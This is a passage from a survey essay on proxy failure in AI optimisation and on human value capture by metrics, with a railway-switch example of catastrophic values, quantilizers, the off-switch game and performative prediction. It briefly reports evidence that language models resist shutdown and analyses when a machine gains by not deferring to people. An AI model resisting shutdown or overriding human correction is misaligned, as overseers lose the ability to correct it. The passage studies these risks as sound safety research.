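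Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their condition for harm compactness. Roughly, it means that changing the world in one direction indefinitely will eventually either break the cost limit or push true value below any given level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, provided the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough. If y could fall to −10 in the example, the machine would push it there just to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would drop to about −5.7.

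Neth finds that compactness is too weak a condition to establish proxy failure. The example satisfies it from any starting point, yet the person who starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising the proxy, because y can't fall below 0. Many real features have a similar floor, including the diversity of a feed, which can't fall below zero.

Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + y))), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, because one can lower y forever without true value falling below 0. Yet maximising the proxy still leads from (3, 3) to the same corner as before, which is still worse than the start.

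### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, some omitted feature is above its minimum. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that any feasible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

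The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point, since the best state has y at 3.32. It satisfies Actual Balance from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), because the best possible result without y is 4.25. Neth also applies the condition to a university department that counts publications. The department might gain from publishing more papers that are each a little less significant, but no number of papers would make up for a total loss of significance.

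Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, so neither condition needs a precise measure of true value. Compactness, however, can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks the states in the same order, as the bounded function shows.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. By the theorem, the omitted features reach their minimum, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that this minimum is worse than the present. Whether a real proxy will do harm therefore depends on facts outside the mathematics, chiefly how low the omitted features can go and how much people would mind. The results also concern only the long run, and Neth notes that they don't show how soon the harm begins.

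Even a proxy that fails can be worth using if measuring the true value takes a lot of effort. In the example, maximising the proxy instead of true value loses about 2.4 units (6.64 − 4.25). The person should therefore measure beauty if the effort uses up 1 unit of value, but she does better with the proxy if it uses up 3.

### How one wrong state can be enough

A proxy can also do harm without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an AI system until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. The paper defines the system's values as catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as the system's optimising power grows without limit. This must happen from every starting point and with every method of optimisation.

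In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and people and the system both score each one from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which their scores differ. If people give no state a score of 1, catastrophic values can pass exactly when the test allows disagreement on at least one state, a share of 1/|X|. The system can then match people's scores on every other state but give the worst state the top score.

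Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

| Switches | Human score | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the system starts out equally likely to choose any setting, and optimisation with pressure b changes the probabilities according to the formula for idealised RLHF. The chance of a crash is 25% at b = 0, 70% at b = 10 and 99% at b = 50. A railway with twenty switches has more than a million settings, so a system could agree with people about all but one of them and still cause a crash.

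The threshold is less strict if people consider some states perfect and use at least three different scores. A system's values can then be catastrophic only if they are wrong about the worst state and every perfect state, since otherwise the system might settle on a perfect one. If 1,000 of a million states were perfect, the values would have to be wrong about at least 1,001.

In a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box, the test requires that the two scores differ by more than a tolerance α in less than a share β of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass this test however small α and β are, as long as both are above zero. The main step is to add a very thin spike to the human scores at the state people value least. Random tests will almost never hit the spike, but a powerful optimiser will end up on it.

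They also consider a system that includes all the right features but weights them differently from people. In their example, a restaurant system counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The same can happen with happiness and beauty. A proxy of 19x + y includes both features, but its maximum is at the corner where y is 0. The weights have to be badly wrong for this to happen, though. Maximising 3x + y gives a true value of 6.23, only 6% below the best.

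These results show which proxies could pass a test, but not which ones training is likely to produce. It would be strange for a system to learn values that match people's everywhere except for a spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned.

### How often a proxy is wrong, and by how much

A simple bound seems to contradict all this. If a proxy is within ε of true value in every state, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value. Let A be the state with the highest proxy score and B the state with the highest true value. A's true value is at most ε below its proxy score. That score is at least as high as B's, which is at most ε below B's true value, so A is at most 2ε worse than B. If the railway system's scores were always within 0.05 of the human ones, it could lose at most 0.1 and would always send both trains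 straight on.

The bound is consistent with the catastrophic examples because it limits the size of the proxy's errors, whereas Cross and colleagues limit only how often they occur. The railway system is wrong about only one state, but by a full point, so ε is 1 and the bound allows any loss. The thin spike has the same effect.

Strong optimisation of a proxy therefore does little damage if the proxy's errors are small everywhere, including in states nobody has seen. But it is hard to know that they are. If a proxy passed a million random tests without an error, one could be fairly confident that its errors were rarer than about three in a million, but one would have learned nothing about their size.

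### Stopping early

If true value rises before it falls, one can try to stop near the top. Someone who started at (3, 3) and stopped when x reached 3.58 would gain almost 10% and lose no beauty. Neth considers a version of this strategy that requires only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When they get worse, one stops, builds a better proxy and starts again.

It may be hard to tell even roughly whether maximising a proxy is doing harm, since people use proxies because true value is hard to observe. The damage may appear only years later. Things may also be getting worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy does some good. An institution that notices the harm may still have legal reasons to continue.

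Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin. They rely on theorems about how common extreme values are. Height has few extremes, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has many. If the quality of the options varies like wealth and the proxy's errors vary like height, the options with the highest scores are mostly very good, and optimisation keeps working. If quality varies like height and the errors vary like wealth, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and more optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

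Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves so much out. But this is a guess about how errors are distributed, which they say nobody can know. Not knowing also weakens their remedy, because a developer who doesn't know where the turning point is can't tell whether a margin is wide enough. Experience with similar systems gives some guidance, such as OpenAI's estimate of how far training could typically move a summarising model before quality fell, though a new model or task might behave differently.

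### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a system that picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market that does not account for whether it causes a crash.

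The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that competent people usually take in the same situation. It ranks those actions by the proxy and draws one at random from the top share q. In the earlier example, the AI system's reward model ranks good answers above mediocre ones but rare bad answers above both. Without selection, the average quality of the system's answers is 0.74. Drawing from the top half raises the average to 0.88, because only 4% of the answers there are bad. Drawing from the top tenth gives 0.80, and from the top 2% gives 0.40, because all of the answers in the top 2% are bad.

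A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of ordinary actions, ranked by the proxy, so any action is at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If ordinary actions cause $10 of unnoticed harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes at most $100 on average, however bad its proxy is. A maximiser has no such limit. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't provide one either, because a high enough score can outweigh the penalty and make a very rare answer common.

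*Explained Simply*, an online introduction to quantilizers, treats the share q as a way to trade effectiveness against risk. The best value is hard to choose because it depends on how often the proxy is wrong about the options it scores highest. The guarantee also depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. People occasionally cause disasters, and a quantilizer with q = 10% could make these ten times as frequent. If no human has ever done a task, there is no ordinary behaviour to start from.

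### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens if the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. These controls alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the machine immediately ruins an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted features only when it uses all the resources this frees to increase the counted ones.

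The person then picks the features for the proxy by their sensitivity, which is how much true value a small increase adds per unit of resources used. Suppose happiness is at 2 and beauty at 4, which uses all the available resources. A little more happiness takes a quarter of the resources that the same amount of beauty would, so its sensitivity is four times as high, and the person tells the machine to raise happiness. As happiness rises and beauty falls, their sensitivities converge, becoming equal when both features reach 3.32. If she switches the machine off at that point, true value will have risen from 6 to 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps of this kind always improve true value as long as the sensitivities differ enough. If the machine can also hold every omitted feature constant during each step, a version of the method converges on the best possible state.

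Neth objects that someone who can measure every feature, and knows how much each one matters, has little need for a proxy. Holding unmeasured features constant is no easier than measuring them. Using several proxies at once helps, but not with a feature that none of them measures.

These objections defeat the guarantee, but updating the proxy can still help. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have noticed his surplus without knowing any sensitivities. Complaints can also reveal a feature that nobody thought to put in the proxy. Both help only if corrections keep pace with the machine, and the proof likewise requires that the machine change the world only slightly between corrections.

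### Keeping the system uncertain about its objective

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analysed this in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine first gives a person who knows which it is the chance to switch it off, the average rises to 6, because she blocks the action when it is bad.

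The advantage of deferring disappears if the machine is confident and the person makes mistakes. If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, acting at once has an expected value of 9, and deferring to her has one of 8.5. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist being switched off, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

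Uncertainty about the objective also doesn't protect a feature that the machine has never considered. A machine that is unsure which of several objectives is right, and learns nothing more, will maximise their average, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. That average is a fixed proxy. If all the candidate objectives omit beauty, the average omits it too, and maximising the average drives beauty to its minimum. To avoid this, the machine has to keep learning from people and be able to learn that all its candidates omit something that matters.

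### Many people and limited control

Most of these remedies rely on someone who can judge whether things are getting better. In the model, this is one person with one fixed utility function. LaCroix emphasises that real AI systems have many principals, the people on whose behalf a system acts. In the feed example, an advertiser might prefer the final state, which has the most revenue, while users prefer the feed as it was at the start. No update to the proxy would then count as a correction for both.

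A single person may not have a complete ranking either. If someone can't rank a poor democracy against a rich country without political freedom, it makes no sense to ask how far a proxy is from her true utility. This is less of a problem for Actual Balance than for the remedies. Neth notes that it doesn't require a complete order, and people who can't rank most outcomes may still agree that losing some omitted feature altogether would be worse than the present.

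Institutions also seldom fully maximise anything, because staff ignore targets they think foolish and rival departments get in the way. Neth accepts that this lack of control might prevent proxy failure but thinks it unwise to count on it, especially with AI systems, which developers train under strong optimisation pressure and may deploy widely. A dean who wants more publications has to persuade colleagues, while a ranking algorithm can apply its proxy to every post that millions of people see.

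For institutions, the most practical remedy may be to raise the lower bounds on features the proxy leaves out. Rules on rest breaks and minimum staffing do this for workers whose employers count only output. An inspector only has to check that a feature is above its lower bound, which is much easier than working out what the feature is worth. But legislators can set lower bounds only for features they know about, and they often learn about a feature only after someone complains of losing it.

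## Value capture: adopting a measure as one's own goal

The theorems on proxy failure assume that people's values stay fixed while something else pursues the proxy. But people can also start to want the proxy for its own sake, and may then stop noticing the mismatch that would have led them to correct the proxy. Nguyen, who named this process value capture, went through it himself. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls giving up better-paid careers because he loved questions about the meaning of life and why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments. He became obsessed with moving up the rankings and wrote technical papers that bored him, because high-status journals published that kind of work. According to 99% Invisible's podcast page on his book *The Score*, nobody had told him to care about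 the rankings, and he nearly left the profession before he stopped chasing them.

### Nguyen's three conditions

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit expression of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or put into numbers.
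3. That expression, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The word "dominate" rules out many ordinary uses of metrics. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may study law school rankings closely, because a degree from a famous school will give her influence. If she would still trade some rank for better training as an activist, the ranking doesn't dominate her choice. Nguyen also excludes the controlled use of a proxy, such as a step target that someone regularly reviews against his own idea of health.

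In wholesale capture, a person's whole conception of a value changes. For example, someone who took a job for the joy of it now cares only about the money, and would say so if asked. In application capture, a person describes her values as she always did but uses a metric to apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common. It is also harder to detect, because she would answer a survey about her values the same way as before. Detecting it would require seeing what she does when her values and the metric conflict, for instance whether she gives up a line of work that she thinks is her best because few people cite it.

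Application capture also makes it harder to tell when controlled use has ended. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a step counter for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about health. Regular reviews help only if the person judges the measure by something other than the measure itself. If she looks at her step count to decide whether the counter has made her fitter, her review relies on the same metric it is supposed to check.

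### Goal displacement and surrogation

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Organisations train officials to follow rules because the rules serve some purpose, and in time the officials treat following the rules as the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. American officials refused him citizenship because his time away on Byrd's expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence they required.

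Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers lose sight of the aim behind a measure and act as though the measure were the aim. For example, a hotel manager who is supposed to improve guests' satisfaction might ignore a noisy boiler because the hotel's satisfaction survey has no question about noise.

The manager has lost track of the difference between the measure and what it represents, and a reminder might be enough to correct him. But a person whose values have been captured may understand that difference. A runner can know that her weekly mileage isn't her health and still care more about the mileage. Value capture also covers people who had no settled goal to displace. A student who arrives at university with a vague wish for a good education may simply accept that a good education means high grades.

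Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation in experiments where participants acted as managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found that people surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. In a 2013 paper, they found that people who had helped select the strategy surrogated less. Both results are plausible, because a manager whose measures disagree has to remember what they are for, and someone who chose the aim is more likely to keep it in mind. But the participants were pursuing a company's strategy in an experiment, so the results don't show that anyone gave up a value of their own.

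### What the law school study found

*Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of American law schools, comes closer to showing capture. It draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students, and on online discussions among applicants. As Nguyen recounts, before *US News and World Report* introduced law school rankings, applicants learned about a school by reading about its mission, talking to people or visiting. Because the schools pursued different aims, choosing one often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, they dominated most applicants' choices.

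Incentives can explain why the schools conformed to the rankings. Applicants have incentives too, since employers care about a school's rank. But Espeland and Sauder concluded that a majority of students seemed to care about rank directly. These students assumed that the point was to get into the "best" school, and let the list define which one that was.

This is good evidence that rankings changed how people chose, and weaker evidence that they changed what people valued. People who discuss their applications online may care more about rank than other applicants do. Someone who expects employers to look at rank will also talk about it much like someone who has adopted it as a goal. Applicants' actual decisions would distinguish these motives better. If an applicant turns down a school that suits her and offers the same job prospects, only because it ranks a few places lower, she probably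 wants the rank for itself.

Incentives explain less in the case of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Nguyen takes this case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The index's committee published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Most people ignored the report, and governments became extremely keen to rise in the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. But governments care about prestige, so some may have wanted to look good without adopting the index as their idea of a good life.

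### The tailoring argument

Even where capture clearly happens, it isn't obvious what is wrong with it. Nguyen's main answer is that values, like clothes, should fit the person who has them. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values serve them better when they adjust those values in the light of their own experience.
2. Large institutions need measures that individuals can't adjust.
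3. A captured person adopts such a measure unmodified.
4. Therefore, her values will tend to fit her life less well than values she had adjusted herself.

The premise about experience draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people don't work out their specific goals from an abstract idea of the good. They try a goal, live with it for a while, and treat interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them with as much control as he could, and came home restored and happy.

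Six experiments by the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin, reported in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), give some support to the idea that measures can spoil an activity. Measuring pastimes such as colouring, walking and reading could lead people to do more of them but enjoy them less. Etkin argues that measurement draws attention to output, which makes a pastime feel like work. This shows a cost of measurement, but not value capture, because someone who had fully adopted the count as her goal might enjoy watching it rise. Capture also typically develops over months or years, which short experiments can't reproduce.

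Boredom and interest are fallible guides. A medical student who gave up anatomy because it bored her would be adjusting her goals to her experience, and would probably be making a mistake. A landlord might find greed satisfying. The premise is therefore more convincing for exercise, hobbies and careers than for what people owe to each other.

People also get their values from parents, friends and religions, so one might also object that it is unfair to single out institutions. Nguyen agrees that values have social sources, but he thinks the important question is what people can do with a value once they have it. A friend taught him to love jazz by showing him the thrill of live improvisation, and she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did. Groups adjust their values too. Improvising comedians, for example, have learned to accept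 every suggestion and build on it, though that rule would not work in a philosophy seminar.

Some parents and religions allow much less adjustment than Nguyen's friend did, and a few metrics allow more. Nguyen's argument therefore supports a distinction between adjustable and rigid values, which only partly matches the one between communities and institutions.

### Why institutions need portable numbers

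Nguyen relies on two books to explain why institutional measures are rigid, *Trust in Numbers* (1995) by the historian Theodore Porter and *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by James Scott. Porter argues that descriptions in words can be subtle and sensitive to context, but readers need a lot of shared background to understand them. Numbers are portable because they leave out most of the context, so people who know little about each other's circumstances can exchange, compare and add them.

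Old English land measures illustrate what is lost this way. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, while an acre is a fixed area. Suppose a family needs 60 acres in a fertile valley and 180 on a dry hillside. A king who gives each soldier a hide gives them different areas, but each soldier can feed his family. If he gives each of them 120 acres, the soldier in the valley can feed two families, and the one on the hillside only two thirds of one.

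The hide is the fairer measure for this purpose. But only local people know the soil, the weather and the movements of game well enough to say how large a hide is in a given place. A clerk in a distant capital can't check their answer the way anyone with a measuring chain can check 120 acres. So as government became more centralised, rulers moved from measures like the hide to measures like the acre. Scott argues that large organisations, including states and corporations, can manage only what they can standardise in this way.

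School grades are a more familiar example. A teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future journalist, and can praise originality in one essay and clarity in another. An admissions officer can't sort thousands of applications by such comments, but she can sort them by average grade in seconds. Nguyen cites the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that schools standardised grades mainly for the benefit of administrators and employers.

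Nguyen argues that better measures would not solve the problem, because the narrowness and rigidity that make a measure useful to a large institution also make it a poor personal value. If each applicant could decide what a law school ranking counted, the ranking would suit applicants better, but employers could no longer use it to compare graduates.

Nguyen's reply is strong when what matters differs from person to person. According to 99% Invisible, his own screen time once soared because he was reading two translations of Kant on his tablet. His son might spend screen time watching mindless videos or making elaborate buildings in Minecraft. Counting minutes more accurately would not distinguish these uses. But his reply is weaker for things that people everywhere count in the same way, such as deaths. Nguyen accepts this and thinks precise shared targets are worth their drawbacks in areas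 such as vaccination and carbon emissions.

### Consent and weak wills

The tailoring argument concerns how well a value fits a person, not how they came to have it, so a metric that someone adopts willingly can still harm them by fitting badly. Many people buy step counters because they expect the numbers to motivate them, and calling this a harm may seem patronising. Nguyen compares such consent to accepting a phone's licence agreement. The buyer really does agree, but she can only accept or reject all of its terms together. Someone who wears a step counter likewise has no say in what counts as a step.

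Consent does matter for whether anyone else should interfere. Nguyen describes capture as a trade-off between efficiency and fit, and he doesn't claim that it is always wrong. An informed adult can reasonably accept that trade-off.

The best reason to adopt a measure as one's own goal is weakness of will. Without a step counter, some people would stay on the sofa rather than spend years adjusting their idea of health to their own experience. For them, a badly fitting goal that gets them outdoors may be better than a well-fitting one they never act on. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends turning dull tasks into games on similar grounds, and Nguyen grants that points and levels seem to help people exercise or learn languages.

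Controlled use conflicts with the reason for wanting a firm target, because a person who may revise her goal whenever it seems not to serve her can also revise it on a wet evening when she doesn't feel like going out. One way to avoid this is to treat the target as fixed from day to day and question it only at set times, say every three months, with a friend who knows what she originally wanted. This preserves most of the motivation and gives her a chance to notice problems such as sore knees.

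Games work in a similar way. A player may desperately want to win for an evening, but the points mean nothing the next day, and she can quit if she stops enjoying the game. Targets at work are harder to give up, because someone who ignores them may lose her job. 99% Invisible reports that Nguyen recommends keeping some ironic distance in such cases. For example, a podcaster can pursue subscribers because she needs them to communicate, but still be willing to lose some of them to say what she wants.

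### Whether capture harms autonomy

Nguyen once held that capture is bad because it takes away people's control over their own values. In the abstract of a preprint of his paper, he calls deliberation about one's values "a central component of our autonomy" and says that people outsource it when a metric captures them. In a note to the published version, he writes that he is undecided about autonomy. He gave up an earlier attempt to explain the harm in those terms after reading feminist philosophers who criticise the ideal of a person who forms her values alone. If people can be autonomous with values they learned from others, it is hard to say why a value learned from a step counter should be different.

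The published paper isn't entirely consistent on this point. In a later note, Nguyen says that by his argument self-tracking devices "significantly undermine procedural autonomy", meaning a person's ability to deliberate about her own aims. One can reconcile the two notes by separating the adoption of a metric from what happens afterwards. A woman may adopt a step count autonomously and still lose the habit of asking whether it suits her. But this would be a loss of autonomy only if autonomy includes ongoing control over the details of one's values, and Nguyen leaves that question open. The tailoring argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it treats such control only as a means to a better fit.

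Helping to set a target doesn't guarantee that it will fit one's values either. Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities departments at his university from budget cuts. In a slightly fictionalised account, he says the group settled on targets of 5% more faculty positions and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to hire people with more creative and varied intellectual interests. But the group needed targets that a changing set of representatives could track for years, and nobody knew how to measure creativity. He calls this value swamping, in which people help to specify a shared goal that then crowds out whatever was too subtle to include.

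His remedy is "value federalism", which sets values at different levels, as a country sets laws at national, state or local level. People would share precise targets for emissions but choose their own reasons to exercise or listen to music. This is sensible advice for clear cases, but it doesn't settle who decides the level for a disputed value.

### Mathematicians and the problems that AI solves

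Mathematicians faced such a dispute in September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that one signatory, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September.

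*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration Tao (2026) posted on his blog, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because mathematicians needed new ideas to do it. They then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution before anyone has gained much understanding from it. Solving problems has therefore become a weaker proxy for understanding, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

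Working on a problem can produce understanding even if you don't solve it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which gave 7, 19, 37 and 61. Taking differences again gave 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences were always 6. He found that for nth powers this process ends in the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He got nowhere with the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

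Understanding also has practical uses. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't just ask for the answers they need and skip the explanations, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported in September that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the company was working with an independent group on how to communicate such results. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of new results, many with proofs that a computer can check. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* defends continued testing on mathematics as a way to develop tools for scientists sooner, and promises to fund workshops on understanding the results. Later that month, the company's *Working with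 academic communities to build scientific understanding* described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and said outside experts would organise groups to make sense of them. OpenAI also pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, defends AI mathematics more directly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks groups of people can interpret AI systems' work as they do other difficult proofs.

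This is possible, but it takes a great deal of work, much of which the companies leave to others. A Chinese news report, *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (吕, 2026), describes the October release as 372 groups of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who read the papers in her field, found unclear reasoning and puzzling citations. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new organisation critical of the AI companies, called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had ignored its own advisers' central recommendation, which was not to test models on hard mathematical problems if outsiders can't use those models.

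The companies' behaviour probably isn't value capture in Nguyen's sense. Capture requires someone to have a rich value or be developing one, and there is little sign that OpenAI pursued mathematical understanding for its own sake before it began counting solved problems. OpenAI uses the problems mainly to test and demonstrate its models. The declaration is right that the goals differ, but that difference doesn't show that a company has lost sight of an earlier goal.

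Mathematicians are better candidates for capture. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) doubts that the mathematical community has made understanding its primary goal, because it has not nurtured students and ideas with the care that the declaration describes. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the field's economics treated the residue of mathematical work as if it were the product long before AI models existed. If they are right, AI has exposed an old confusion. When people had to understand a problem to solve it, a department that hired on the basis of solved problems usually got people with insight, whether it cared about the insight or the solutions.

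Gowers declined to sign for a different reason. He agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, others the reverse, and many are somewhere in between. He thinks this variety has been good for the field, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. His objection resembles Nguyen's worry about value swamping. A short declaration that thousands of people can sign has to name one primary goal, and each signer has to accept it as written. For a mathematician who loves problems for their own sake, solving them was never a proxy for understanding, and an AI system that solves them first takes away something she valued directly.

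## Models that change the people they describe

In value capture, a person sees a measure and adopts it as a goal. A model can also change people who have never heard of it, and it becomes more accurate if they change in the direction it predicted. Performativity is the ability of a model or prediction to change what it describes. It weakens the usual defence of preference models, that they predict people well, because a model might predict people well only after helping to change them to match its predictions.

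### Looping effects and option prices

In the 1990s the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking described "looping effects". People, unlike electrons, can learn what a label implies and change their behaviour, and the label may then be revised to fit them. One of his main examples was multiple personality. Early patients typically had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis spread in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, therapists looked for more personalities, patients learned what therapists expected, and a dozen or more became common. Psychiatrists then revised their description of the condition to fit the new patients.

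The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a case where the model's fit can be measured. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, contracts that let their owner buy or sell a share at a fixed price. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and its early prices often differed substantially from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the values on the sheets and sold those priced above them, which pushed prices towards the formula's. By the end of the decade the formula fitted well. It fitted worse again after the stock market crash of October 1987, because traders began to charge more than the formula's price for options that pay out in a crash.

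The sheets may be only part of the reason prices fit the formula well in those years. Trading also became cheaper during the 1970s, which made the formula's assumption of costless trading more realistic, so prices might have moved closer to the formula's predictions even without the sheets.

People can use a prediction without changing what it predicts. They carry umbrellas because of a weather forecast, but this doesn't affect the rain. A traffic forecast can change traffic, and drivers can make it false by avoiding the road where it predicts a jam. MacKenzie used the term "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases where using a model makes the world more like the model. Showing that this has happened requires evidence of what would have happened without the model.

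### When retraining settles on a worse outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this idea into mathematical form. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model, so that an organisation using a model with settings θ will observe data from a distribution D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces. There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

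- It is stable if no other model would fit the data from D(θ) better. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- It is optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, given that each model produces its own data.

One of their examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all borrowers are alike and 10% of them default at the lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of risk that the bank predicts, it raises the interest by enough to add half a point to the actual default rate. The bank starts from the historical figure of 10% and retrains every year:

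| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

At 20% the prediction is exactly right, and nothing in the bank's data suggests a problem, yet twice as many people default as before. Had the bank predicted no defaults and charged everyone the lowest rate, it would have been wrong about one borrower in ten. Even so, its average squared error would have been 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point. (The bank may still prefer the stable point if the extra interest more than covers its losses.)

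An optimal model can be bad for people too, since optimal only means that its errors are small. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same calculation applies to a feed. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another would click on political videos, and that a prediction moves each group's rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the prediction's own distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and those are the rates that result. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, but the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its average error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, because it has made the groups more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

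Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and its error measure is well behaved. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. If the effect is too strong, retraining may never settle. An app that predicts a clear bridge might send everyone there and cause a jam, then predict a jam and leave the bridge empty. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining does settle, but on the model with the highest performative risk.

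The better-known problem of people gaming a model is also a form of performative prediction. A loan applicant might close some credit lines to look safer without becoming any more likely to repay. This makes the bank's model less accurate, as Goodhart's law would suggest, whereas charging more interest made it more accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both kinds and warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name.

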